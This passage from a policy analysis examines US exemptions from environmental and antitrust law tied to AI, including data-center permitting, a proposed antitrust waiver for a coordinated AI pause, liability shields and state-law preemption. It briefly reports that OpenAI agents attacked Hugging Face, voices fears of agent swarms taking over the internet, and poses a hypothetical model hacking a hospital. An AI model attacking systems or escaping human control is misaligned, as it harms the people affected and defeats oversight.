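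A broader exemption from environmental law comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run in a war or an emergency. Since 2015, companies have not been liable for environmental violations that were necessary to comply with such an order. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last no more than 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. In Executive Order 14262, *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid* (April 2025), Trump cited demand from AI data centers and told the Energy Department to use section 202(c) more. The department has since kept several coal plants open past their planned retirement. During a winter storm in January 2026, it also authorized the Texas grid operator to call on data centers' backup generators.

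The main order on data centers, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (July 2025), relies much less on security. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and find projects that can skip them, and it directs the EPA to change pollution regulations that slow construction. A project can qualify if it protects national security, but also if it costs at least $500 million, adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, or is selected by one of four cabinet secretaries. A large data center used to generate advertisements could therefore get the same treatment as one used for military intelligence.

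To speed up construction, the EPA has also moved to let companies start building before they have an air permit, as long as they build only the parts of a plant that don't pollute. OpenAI had asked for something broader in its March 2025 proposals to the White House, which included "AI economic zones" with faster permits and presented AI largely as a race with China.

| Measure | What it relaxes | Main reason given |
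|---|---|---|
| Coal proclamations | New limits on toxic air pollution | National security |
| Section 202(c) orders | Environmental laws that conflict with the order | Emergency shortage of electricity |
| Executive Order 14318 | Environmental reviews and permits | Speed, with security as one way to qualify |
| EPA policy on construction | The need for an air permit before building starts | Speed |

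The administration also tried to have a Clean Air Act lawsuit against an AI developer dismissed. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued SpaceXAI, alleging that its smokestacks violate the Act. In October 2026 a judge ruled against the administration, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026). Congress let citizens enforce the Act because it expected that governments sometimes wouldn't. If a president could end such suits at will, he could in effect exempt any polluter without making the findings that section 112(i)(4) requires or observing its two-year limit.

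### What a later president can undo

Presidential exemptions are quick because they skip the work that goes into a rule. The EPA took almost two and a half years to turn its draft copper smelter rule into a final one, consulting residents, tribal governments and companies. Trump exempted Freeport from it with one proclamation. A successor can withdraw relief just as fast. For instance, Trump's order on data center permits revoked an order President Biden had issued six months earlier, which offered federal land for AI data centers.

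But an exemption can last long enough for the government to replace it with something more durable. The coal exemptions would have run until July 2029, six months into the next presidency. Now that the EPA has repealed the limits, the next president can't bring them back by canceling a proclamation. The agency would have to propose new limits, take public comments and defend the result in court, which could easily take years. The EPA is also rewriting the chemical rule, according to *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* (Gardiner, 2026). Lipton and Joselow found that the exemptions gave Trump time to appoint former industry lobbyists to the agency, who then worked to weaken the rules.

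Companies also make lasting decisions while an exemption is in force. A utility that cancels its order for pollution controls can't install them as soon as a new president takes office. A data center built after a shortened review will probably operate for decades. Because section 707 protects companies that comply even with an invalid order, revoking the glyphosate order would probably not expose a company to suits over what it had already done to comply.

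Pollution is the hardest effect to reverse. Independent experts who measured the air near an exempted chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, over five days in August 2026 found carcinogens well above the levels the federal government considers safe, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Waived the Pollution Rules at a Texas Plant* (2026). The 2024 rule's deadline for controlling ethylene oxide had been in July, so the rule might have prevented some of this pollution, though five days of measurements can't show how much. In April an exempted sterilizer near Richmond, Virginia, leaked 580 pounds of ethylene oxide through a faulty valve, more than its permit allows in a year. The new rule might not have stopped that accident. Neighbors of either plant who develop cancer years from now will find it almost impossible to prove that the plant caused it.

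## What AI developers have asked for on antitrust, liability and state law

Most of what AI developers want would take an act of Congress, whereas the president alone could grant polluters their exemptions. Anthropic has asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers can discuss slowing AI development together. OpenAI has sought protection from liability, and several companies want federal law to override state AI laws. The developers disagree about much of this. As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have granted none of it.

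### Why an agreement to pause could be illegal in itself

The antitrust request grew out of a worry about AI systems that can design their own successors. By June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Anthropic expected to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that paused alone would mostly lose its lead to a rival. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every developer to pause large training runs for six months, but no developer did. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

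Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the effects of most such agreements under the "rule of reason", but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever reasons the companies give. The antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that rivals who paused together would formally be agreeing to hold back their products. A court that treated this as a limit on output would disregard any evidence that the models are dangerous.

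The rule of reason might not protect the developers either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A company can defend an agreement by arguing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition is bad for the public. Developers who said they had to pause because racing made AI dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

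Developers' situation differs from the engineers' in ways that might help them. The engineers' rule applied to every job, however simple, while developers could limit a pause to models that had failed a safety test. Also, most of the people at risk from AI are not customers who could choose a safer product. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for such reasons, but finding out would take years of litigation, which a company's lawyers have to consider.

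The legal risk also depends on how the developers design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, and highest if they sign a contract with one another. They could instead each hire the same auditor to run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they would also be a plaintiff's best proof of an agreement.

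### The Latta amendment

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted an exemption in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have added it to the House's annual defense bill.

The first clause lets companies share information or help one another, in good faith, to deal with a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" without having to notify the government. The next clause covers coordinated delays or limits on the training, testing, release or use of AI. Companies must first notify the Attorney General and the FTC of these in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they don't have to wait for approval.

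The covered risks are mostly severe:

- AI that substantially helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that people can no longer properly monitor, control or shut down
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these
- theft or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that significantly threatens national security
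- weaknesses that let outsiders steal, copy or tamper with a model, if this could lead to one of the first four dangers or would benefit one of those countries

The last item includes distillation, so American developers could work together to stop a company controlled by the Chinese government from copying a model this way, even if the copied model posed no particular danger. Stopping the copying would also protect the developers' revenue.

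The exemption is an affirmative defense. A developer that is sued must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted purpose, although the definition of "exclusively" allows an insubstantial amount of other use. Companies that receive information must also have internal controls to stop their staff from using it for other purposes. The amendment takes its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 Act on cyber-threat information. That definition includes state antitrust law where it is consistent with federal law.

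The amendment's drafting has two gaps. First, it says the exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanging price information, but this limit applies only to the clause on sharing information. The clause on delays wouldn't cover an agreement on prices anyway, but it might cover an agreement to withhold a model from a particular group of customers, because that limits the model's use. Second, the text exempts exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay but doesn't mention the agreement to delay. Congress would presumably mean to protect both, since the companies have to give notice of the delay itself, but a company facing a large lawsuit would want that protection written into the law.

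The public would learn little about a pause, because the notices are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and the government can use them only to decide whether to go to court. Customers and smaller developers might never find out why a model was late. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, by contrast, the Attorney General must publish a finding before an agreement takes effect.

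The Attorney General or the FTC can ask a court for an injunction if either determines that companies are acting in bad faith or are "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". That determination also appears to remove the exemption, though the amendment doesn't specify whether companies would lose it for past conduct. The provision is a useful check on collusion, but it also makes the protection depend on staying in the administration's favor, which Anthropic would have reason to be nervous about after its dispute with the Pentagon.

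Suppose three developers discover that their newest models can help a novice make a dangerous virus.

| What the developers do | Result under the amendment |
|---|---|
| Share the test that revealed the problem | Exempt, without any notice |
| Notify the government, then delay the models for three months | Exempt if they can prove that safety was the exclusive purpose |
| Delay the models without notifying the government | Not exempt |
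| Agree not to cut prices during the delay | Not exempt |
| Continue the delay after the FTC finds it unreasonable | Apparently no longer exempt, and the FTC can seek an injunction |

The amendment has no sunset clause, so Congress would have to repeal the exemption to end it. Filing an amendment is only a request for the House Rules Committee to allow a vote, and it is unclear whether Latta's got a vote.

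### The Senate provision and the defense bill

Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption apparently didn't survive the negotiations that followed, and the subject had become far more contentious by the time Gold reported it in September.

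As of early December, Congress appears not to have passed a final defense bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, as Cooper and Burke (2026) describe in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. On November 17 the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass the bill without provisions he thought would harm the AI chip industry. Negotiators could still add an exemption, but it would be against the administration's wishes.

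### Amodei asks for a narrow waiver

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

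Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Next, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second step is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said officials would not have to take part in the talks.

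The administration described a broader request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei had asked only to protect conversations, so the officials exaggerated his request. They did not exaggerate by much, given where the talks were meant to lead. His plan also includes limits on the pace of progress, and protecting the talks would be of little use if the resulting agreement were illegal.

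President Trump objected to regulation in general. He called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders wanted rules that, if strongly enforced, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This fits poorly with the accusation that the leaders want rules to keep out competitors, which assumes that they would profit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had made chairman of the FTC, also rejected the request. The FTC's opposition matters more than most because the agency enforces the antitrust laws.

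David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said in August that a federal agency to test AI models would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" (Fortune, 2026). The same objection applies at least as well to a voluntary slowdown, which Chinese developers would have no reason to join. Amodei argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead if it keeps advanced chips out of China. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead and how well the export controls work.

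OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the slowdown and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later he wrote that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin work. Companies can let in evaluators and compare safety methods under existing law, but Altman did not claim that they could also agree on how fast to develop their products. People who have taken his statement to mean that no waiver is necessary are going further than he did.

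A federal waiver would not exempt AI developers from European competition law, which applies to agreements that affect European customers. Constantin observes that in Europe Amodei "has nobody to ask" for an equivalent waiver.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers are getting less for their money as a result. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide.

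*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. It also uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake, which would be unnecessary if the agreement is illegal per se.

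The potential damages are large even if each customer lost little. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that the slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5% less. Each customer has lost $12, for a total of $240 million, which the law triples to $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

The plaintiffs will have trouble proving an agreement, however. Several executives praising the same essay isn't a contract to hold back products, and Amodei had written that parts of his plan would need government support. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that companies are free to lobby together for a law, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.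 That work was probably legal if the companies were comparing safety tests, but they have a serious legal problem if they were discussing release dates.

The court appears not to have ruled on any of this yet. Whatever it decides, the suit gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about legal doubts rather than ask the government to resolve them.

### Would an exemption protect the leaders?

Critics of the request suspect a commercial motive. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call it "a ruse". Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself.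 He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed that everyone slow down.

A slowdown would not obviously protect Anthropic's lead. If the top four companies stopped for six months, a fifth that hadn't joined would have six months to catch up. The leaders would benefit if they could make the fifth company stop too, or if their shared safety standards became requirements that only a rich company could meet. Even then, much of the gain might come from saving money, because training a frontier model is very expensive and companies that no longer fear being overtaken can spend less without lowering their prices. The criticism is therefore a good reason to forbid boycotts and discussions of price, and to let smaller developers see any agreement, but a weaker reason to forbid every pause.

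Anthropic has also asked for rules that would bind it. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Mandatory testing may have that effect, but a company that only wanted relief from the law would be unlikely to ask for it.

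### Alternatives to an exemption

The Justice Department and the FTC could publish guidance on which kinds of cooperation they consider legal. They withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into new ones. Several submissions have asked them to address AI safety, and Felstead wants them to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies can issue guidance without a vote in Congress, but it doesn't bind judges, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. It would help most with routine exchanges of safety information, which are probably already legal but still worry lawyers.

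Congress has already done something similar for joint research. Under a 1984 law that it later broadened, companies that register a research venture with the two agencies risk only ordinary rather than triple damages, and courts must apply the rule of reason. These protections should suit a shared safety laboratory, but probably not an agreement to hold back products.

A supervised voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act could go further, because it also gives companies a defense against private suits. Section 708 is already law, and it requires the transcripts and official scrutiny that the Latta amendment lacks. But it fits awkwardly, since the Act is mainly meant to get companies to produce more, and this agreement would have them produce less or later. The president would also have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, and an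 administration that sees the slowdown as a way for companies to protect themselves from competition is unlikely to do so. Any developer could also refuse to sign.

A legal duty to pause would avoid most of these problems. If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified danger threshold, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone, as Felstead explains. The duty would also bind a developer that preferred to keep racing. Amodei moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

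A duty is the best of these options, mainly because someone other than the companies would decide. It is also the hardest to get, because Congress would have to define the thresholds and find people able to measure them, and a threshold that made sense one year could be useless the next. A section 708 agreement would be a reasonable stopgap in an emergency, if an administration wanted one.

### Liability

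OpenAI asked for liability protection in its March 2025 proposals to the White House, which also sought faster permits for data centers. Companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government would share what they learned and give officials access to their models. In return, they would get protection from liability, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI was requesting a security-based exemption, since it presented the arrangement as a way to strengthen national security and keep ahead of China.

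In the spring of 2026, OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that had much less to do with security. It would have protected a frontier developer from liability for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, even if the developer had been careless, as long as it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, which appears not to have become law.

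In its March 2026 framework for AI legislation, the White House offered developers narrower protection. It recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, and warned against open-ended liability that would encourage excessive litigation.

The recommendation protects developers best in cases of misuse, because it covers only a third party's conduct. If a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital, the recommendation would probably protect the developer from state penalties, even if the developer had neglected obvious safeguards. If the model breaks into the hospital on its own during a test, there is no third party, and the developer remains exposed. The developer of a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice would not be protected either.

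Several bills would increase developers' liability instead. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. People could sue a developer in federal court over a defective design or a missing warning, much as they can sue a carmaker, and states could keep stronger rules. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers and displace some state laws. Congress does not appear to have passed either.

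Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, by contrast, would protect developers of AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use. These developers would get immunity for errors if they published enough about how their system works and where it fails. Lummis reasons that a doctor who knows a tool's limits is well placed to catch its mistakes. Her argument is about who can best prevent harm, not about security, and it wouldn't extend to a chatbot that anyone can use. This bill has not become law either.

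The other proposals for relief, a nuclear-style liability cap with compulsory insurance and more lenient treatment of companies that report cyberattacks, come mainly from researchers, insurers and the administration.

### State law

Developers have asked most persistently for relief from state AI laws. In its March 2025 proposals, OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures and warned that complying with them could help Chinese competitors. Google also asked for federal preemption that month. California and New York have since passed laws that require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

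In May 2025, soon after the request, the House passed a budget bill that would have granted it by stopping states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, argued that conflicting state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal standard in place of the state laws. Republican governors and child-safety groups also objected. On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

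That autumn Republican leaders tried to put a moratorium in the annual defense bill, and failed again. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. But an executive order can't displace state law by itself, so a developer still has to obey a California statute until Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

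In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their control over where data centers are built, and their rules for their own use of AI. The White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. If Congress followed both recommendations, few state or federal rules would apply specifically to frontier development, which comes close to a scope exclusion.

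| Proposal | Role of security or China | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | A main argument, along with conflicting state rules | Removed by the Senate |
| Moratorium in the 2025 defense bill | Much the same | Left out of the bill |
| December 2025 executive order | Prominent | In effect, but cannot preempt state law |
| March 2026 White House framework | One reason among several | A recommendation to Congress |
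| Blackburn's 2026 draft bill | Secondary to a single national standard and protection for children and artists | Not enacted |
| GUARDRAILS Act, a 2026 Democratic bill to undo the executive order | None | Not enacted |

The argument about China gives only limited support for preempting state laws. A Chinese company that sells AI in California has to follow California's rules too, so these laws don't favor foreign companies there. They could still slow development at home, but publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Developers have a better argument, unrelated to security, which is that they train one model for the whole country and could not comply with two states that required incompatible things of it. A single federal standard or a moratorium would solve that problem, but a moratorium would leave no standard in place.

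Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a bare moratorium much less likely. A trade in which Congress replaces some state laws with federal duties is more plausible. Amodei's five principles would give negotiators a starting point, though Trump would still have to sign the bill.

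## Which exemptions were reversed, and what became of oversight

Congress has granted none of the AI developers' requests, so any comparison has to use exemptions for other industries. The nine historical cases include 25 exemptions with known beneficiaries and at least an approximate starting date. Closely related rules share a row in the table. The table excludes sales of AI chips to China because they still need a license. Years are counted from the grant until the exemption first ended, narrowed or lapsed.

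| Exemption | Granted by | Security argument | What changed it | State in December 2026 | Years to first reversal | Oversight that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime pause in antitrust cases, 1942 | President | Trials slowed war production | Government cancelled it after the war | Ended | 6 at most | Prosecutions resumed |
| Weapons contractors' indemnity, 1940s | Executive agencies | Firms would refuse the work | Nothing | In force | None | Safety fines from 1988 |
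| Voluntary agreements, 1950 | Congress | Korean War mobilization | Congress cut immunity to a defense in 1975 | In force | 25 | Official chair, transcripts |
| Oil cartel and Iran clearance, 1953–54 | Two presidents' administrations | Oil supply, Soviet influence | Nothing | Used up | None | Senate hearings 20 years later |
| AT&T keeps Western Electric, 1956 | Justice Department | Western's weapons work | Breakup in 1984 | Ended | 28 | Judge reviewed second settlement |
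| Reactor liability cap, 1957 | Congress | Lead in nuclear technology | Federal indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982 | In force to 2065 | 25 | Licensing, inspection |
| Indemnity for unusual hazards, 1958 | Congress | Firms would refuse the work | Nothing | In force | None | Senior official must approve |
| Weapons plants outside waste law, 1976 | Energy officials' own reading | Secrecy, warhead production | Court ruling in 1984 | Ended | 8 | Safety board, state permits |
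| Contractor defense (*Boyle*), 1988 | Supreme Court | Military design choices | Nothing | In force | None | Courts examine official approval |
| "Other transaction" agreements, 1989 | Congress | Access to new technology | Nothing | In force, much expanded | None | Audits, patchy records |
| Encryption exports, 1996 | President | Safer banks and networks | Nothing | In force | None | Technical reviews |
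| Satellites off munitions list, 1996 | President | Bargaining over Chinese missile exports | Congress reversed it in 1999 | Mostly restored in 2014, not for China | 3 | Monitors at launches |
| Boeing tanker lease, 2001 | Congress | Worn-out tankers | Congress withdrew it in 2004 | Ended | 3 | Competition in 2011 |
| SAFETY Act, 2002 | Congress | More anti-terrorism products | Nothing | In force | None | Product reviews |
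| Phone surveillance outside EU privacy law, 2002 | National governments' own reading | National security belongs to states | Court ruling in 2020 | Ended | 18 | Independent review of storage orders |
| Future Combat Systems agreement, 2003 | Army | Flexible development | Army replaced it in 2005 | Ended | 2 | Certified costs |
| Immunity from Iraqi law, reissued 2004 | Occupation authority | Contractors needed in a war zone | Lapsed in 2009 | Ended | 5 | Iraqi courts |
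| Phone companies' past help, 2008 | Congress | Future cooperation | Nothing | In force | None | Inspectors general, secret court |
| Obeying section 702 directives, 2008 | Congress | Foreign intelligence | Nothing, though section 702 lapsed | In force for existing directives | None | Secret court's yearly review |
| Battlefield immunity (*Saleh*), 2009 | Appeals court | Military command in war | Supreme Court rejected it in 2026 | Ended | 17 | Ordinary trials |
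| Cyber-threat sharing, 2015 | Congress | Shared warnings | Lapsed in 2025 and 2026 | In force to December 11 | 10 | Inspector general reports |
| Korean chip factories in China, 2023 | Commerce Department | Protecting an ally's firms | Annual licenses replaced standing permission | Narrowed | 2 | Yearly license review |
| AI Act security exclusion, 2024 | EU lawmakers | National security belongs to states | Nothing | In force | None | National rules only |
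| Clean Air Act exemptions, 2025 | President | Electricity, chemical supply | Nothing | In force, but coal limits repealed | None | Reports to Congress, lawsuits |
| Glyphosate order, 2026 | President | Phosphorus supply | Nothing | In force, untested | None | Agriculture secretary's directions |

### Counting the reversals

Nine of the 25 exemptions (36%) ended completely. Another four were narrowed or allowed to lapse, which brings the total to 13 (52%). Most exemptions were therefore reversed only if partial or temporary changes, such as a six-week lapse, count the same as abolition.

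Some of the nine endings are debatable. AT&T still owned Western Electric after the breakup, although it had lost the local companies that bought Western's equipment. French telephone companies still store everyone's data, under orders that the government now has to justify. Counting both cases as narrowings leaves seven complete endings, or 28%, while the total of endings and narrowings stays at 13. Three of the untouched exemptions date from 2024 or later and have had little time to be ended or narrowed. If they are excluded and all nine endings are counted, 41% of the exemptions ended and 59% either ended or were narrowed.

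Reversals tended to come early or very late. Seven of the 13 came within eight years. Fourteen exemptions were still intact after ten years, and only five of those have since ended or shrunk, all in their seventeenth year or later. Older exemptions may last partly because people stop paying attention to them. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study of policies decided by referendum, attributes their persistence mainly to fading interest after the vote. It finds no evidence that a policy builds its own support over time. Exemptions may differ because the firms that benefit from them have a strong reason to keep paying attention.

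### Congress adjusts its exemptions but rarely ends them

Presidents, agencies and the occupation authority in Iraq granted 12 of the exemptions, and six of those ended completely. Congress granted nine, and only one of those, the tanker lease, ended completely. If it made no difference who granted an exemption, a result this low for Congress, one ending or none, would occur by chance about 8% of the time. But the gap is much smaller, seven of 12 against four of nine, if exemptions that were narrowed or lapsed are also counted.

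Congress reversed the exemption for satellites, a judge ended the one for weapons plants, and Iraq insisted on jurisdiction over contractors. Executive relief seems to have been fragile because so many other institutions could challenge it. The usual explanation is that a new president can revoke what an old one granted, and *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) likewise stresses how easily later administrations can change executive orders. Only the Korean factories clearly fit that explanation, since there a new administration withdrew its predecessor's grant on its own initiative.

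Encryption fits this explanation worst. Any president since 1996 could have tried to bring back the old export limits, and none has, even after September 11.

Research on major laws helps explain why Congress seldom ends its own exemptions. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) used newspapers and reference works to compile major repeals from 1877 to 2012, then modeled how long laws survive. Repeal was most likely when a united majority had just taken power after a long time in the minority. Such a majority has little reason to repeal security exemptions, because they often have support in both parties, as the telephone immunity and the cyber-sharing law did. The one repeal among the nine doesn't fit the partisan pattern either, since a Republican Congress withdrew the tanker lease under a Republican president.

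Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied amendment rather than repeal. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of passage also make laws less durable. The reactor cap and the telephone immunity both passed under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. Congress has repeatedly revised the terms of the reactor cap, as the study would predict, but it has left the telephone immunity alone for 18 years. There was less to revise, because the immunity had served its purpose once the courts dismissed the suits.

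### Exemptions that outlast the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government power grows in a crisis and afterward falls only partway back, a pattern called the "ratchet effect". The evidence, which Econlib summarizes, comes from the two world wars and the Great Depression. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress often repealed laws made for war soon after the war ended, which complicates Higgs's argument.

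Both patterns appear in the table. The antitrust pause of 1942 ended after the war it was meant for. The history of the Defense Production Act is closer to what Higgs would expect. Congress let the Act's price controls expire in 1953 but kept its antitrust protection for voluntary agreements. This isn't surprising, since businesses had good reason to dislike price controls and to want antitrust relief.

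Whether the emergency has a recognizable end also matters. According to Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely*, President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration for Korea stayed in force until 1976 and helped justify sending troops to Vietnam. Terrorism and competition with China have no clear endpoint, such as an armistice, to prompt a review.

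### Expiry dates mostly lead to renewal

Four of the exemptions had expiry dates: the reactor cap, the section 702 immunity, the cyber-sharing protection and the Clean Air Act exemptions. None has ended completely. The reactor cap is the strongest evidence against relying on sunset clauses to end exemptions, because Congress meant it to last ten years and has now extended it to 2065.

Most studies of security laws are just as discouraging. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that expiry dates make such laws easier to pass, because doubtful legislators expect a later review that never really happens. Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, describe an Australian example. In 2003 parliament gave the domestic intelligence agency power to question and detain people for three years. When these powers were due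 to expire, a committee recommended renewing them for five years, but parliament renewed them for ten. In 2014 it extended them again before the scheduled review, having adopted only one of an independent monitor's six recommendations for restraining the questioning power.

Only four members of the House of Lords spoke in a 2003 debate on renewing indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, and only 13 members of the Commons attended a 2006 debate on renewing control orders, according to *Sunset Clauses*, a post on a University of Birmingham blog. *Do sunset clauses work* (2016), which examines two Australian and three British anti-terrorism laws, concludes that their sunset clauses did not help parliament hold the government to account.

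Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), however, reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament did expire. His study was not confined to security laws, which may explain some of the difference. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, cites the repeated renewals of section 702 as evidence that expiry dates make Congress deliberate. The renewal fights did produce reforms and much public argument, but very little of it was about the companies' immunity.

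These studies are mostly about the government's powers over people. An exemption for firms should be even easier to renew, because firms, unlike terrorism suspects, can afford lobbyists.

A deadline helped end contractors' immunity in Iraq because the Iraqi government wanted it gone and could refuse to renew it. Senator Paul, an opponent of the cyber-sharing law, can also block a long renewal, but he is using the deadline to seek something other than an end to the exemption. A sunset clause is therefore most likely to end an exemption when someone who objects to the exemption itself can refuse to renew it. Otherwise, it mainly creates uncertainty. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes a security company's policy chief who calls short renewals of the cyber-sharing law "counterproductive".

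### Scandals, victims and dependence

Exemptions seem to end faster when there is a scandal. A public scandal preceded the end of the satellite transfer, the tanker lease, the immunity in Iraq and the weapons plants' exemption. Future Combat Systems had no comparable scandal, but it drew the attention of the senator who had investigated the tanker lease. Those five endings took two to eight years. Of the other four, only the wartime antitrust pause ended that quickly.

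A scandal can end an exemption, but it can also lead to one by exposing firms to lawsuits. The telephone companies are the clearest example. Congress gave them immunity after newspapers exposed their help with government surveillance, and left it in place after the 2013 leaks.

Having identifiable victims makes surprisingly little difference to whether an exemption is reversed. The defense that defeated the drowned pilot's father in *Boyle* has lasted 38 years, while the tanker lease, which harmed taxpayers in general, lasted three. Injured people can sue, but that doesn't force Congress or the judges to change the rule.

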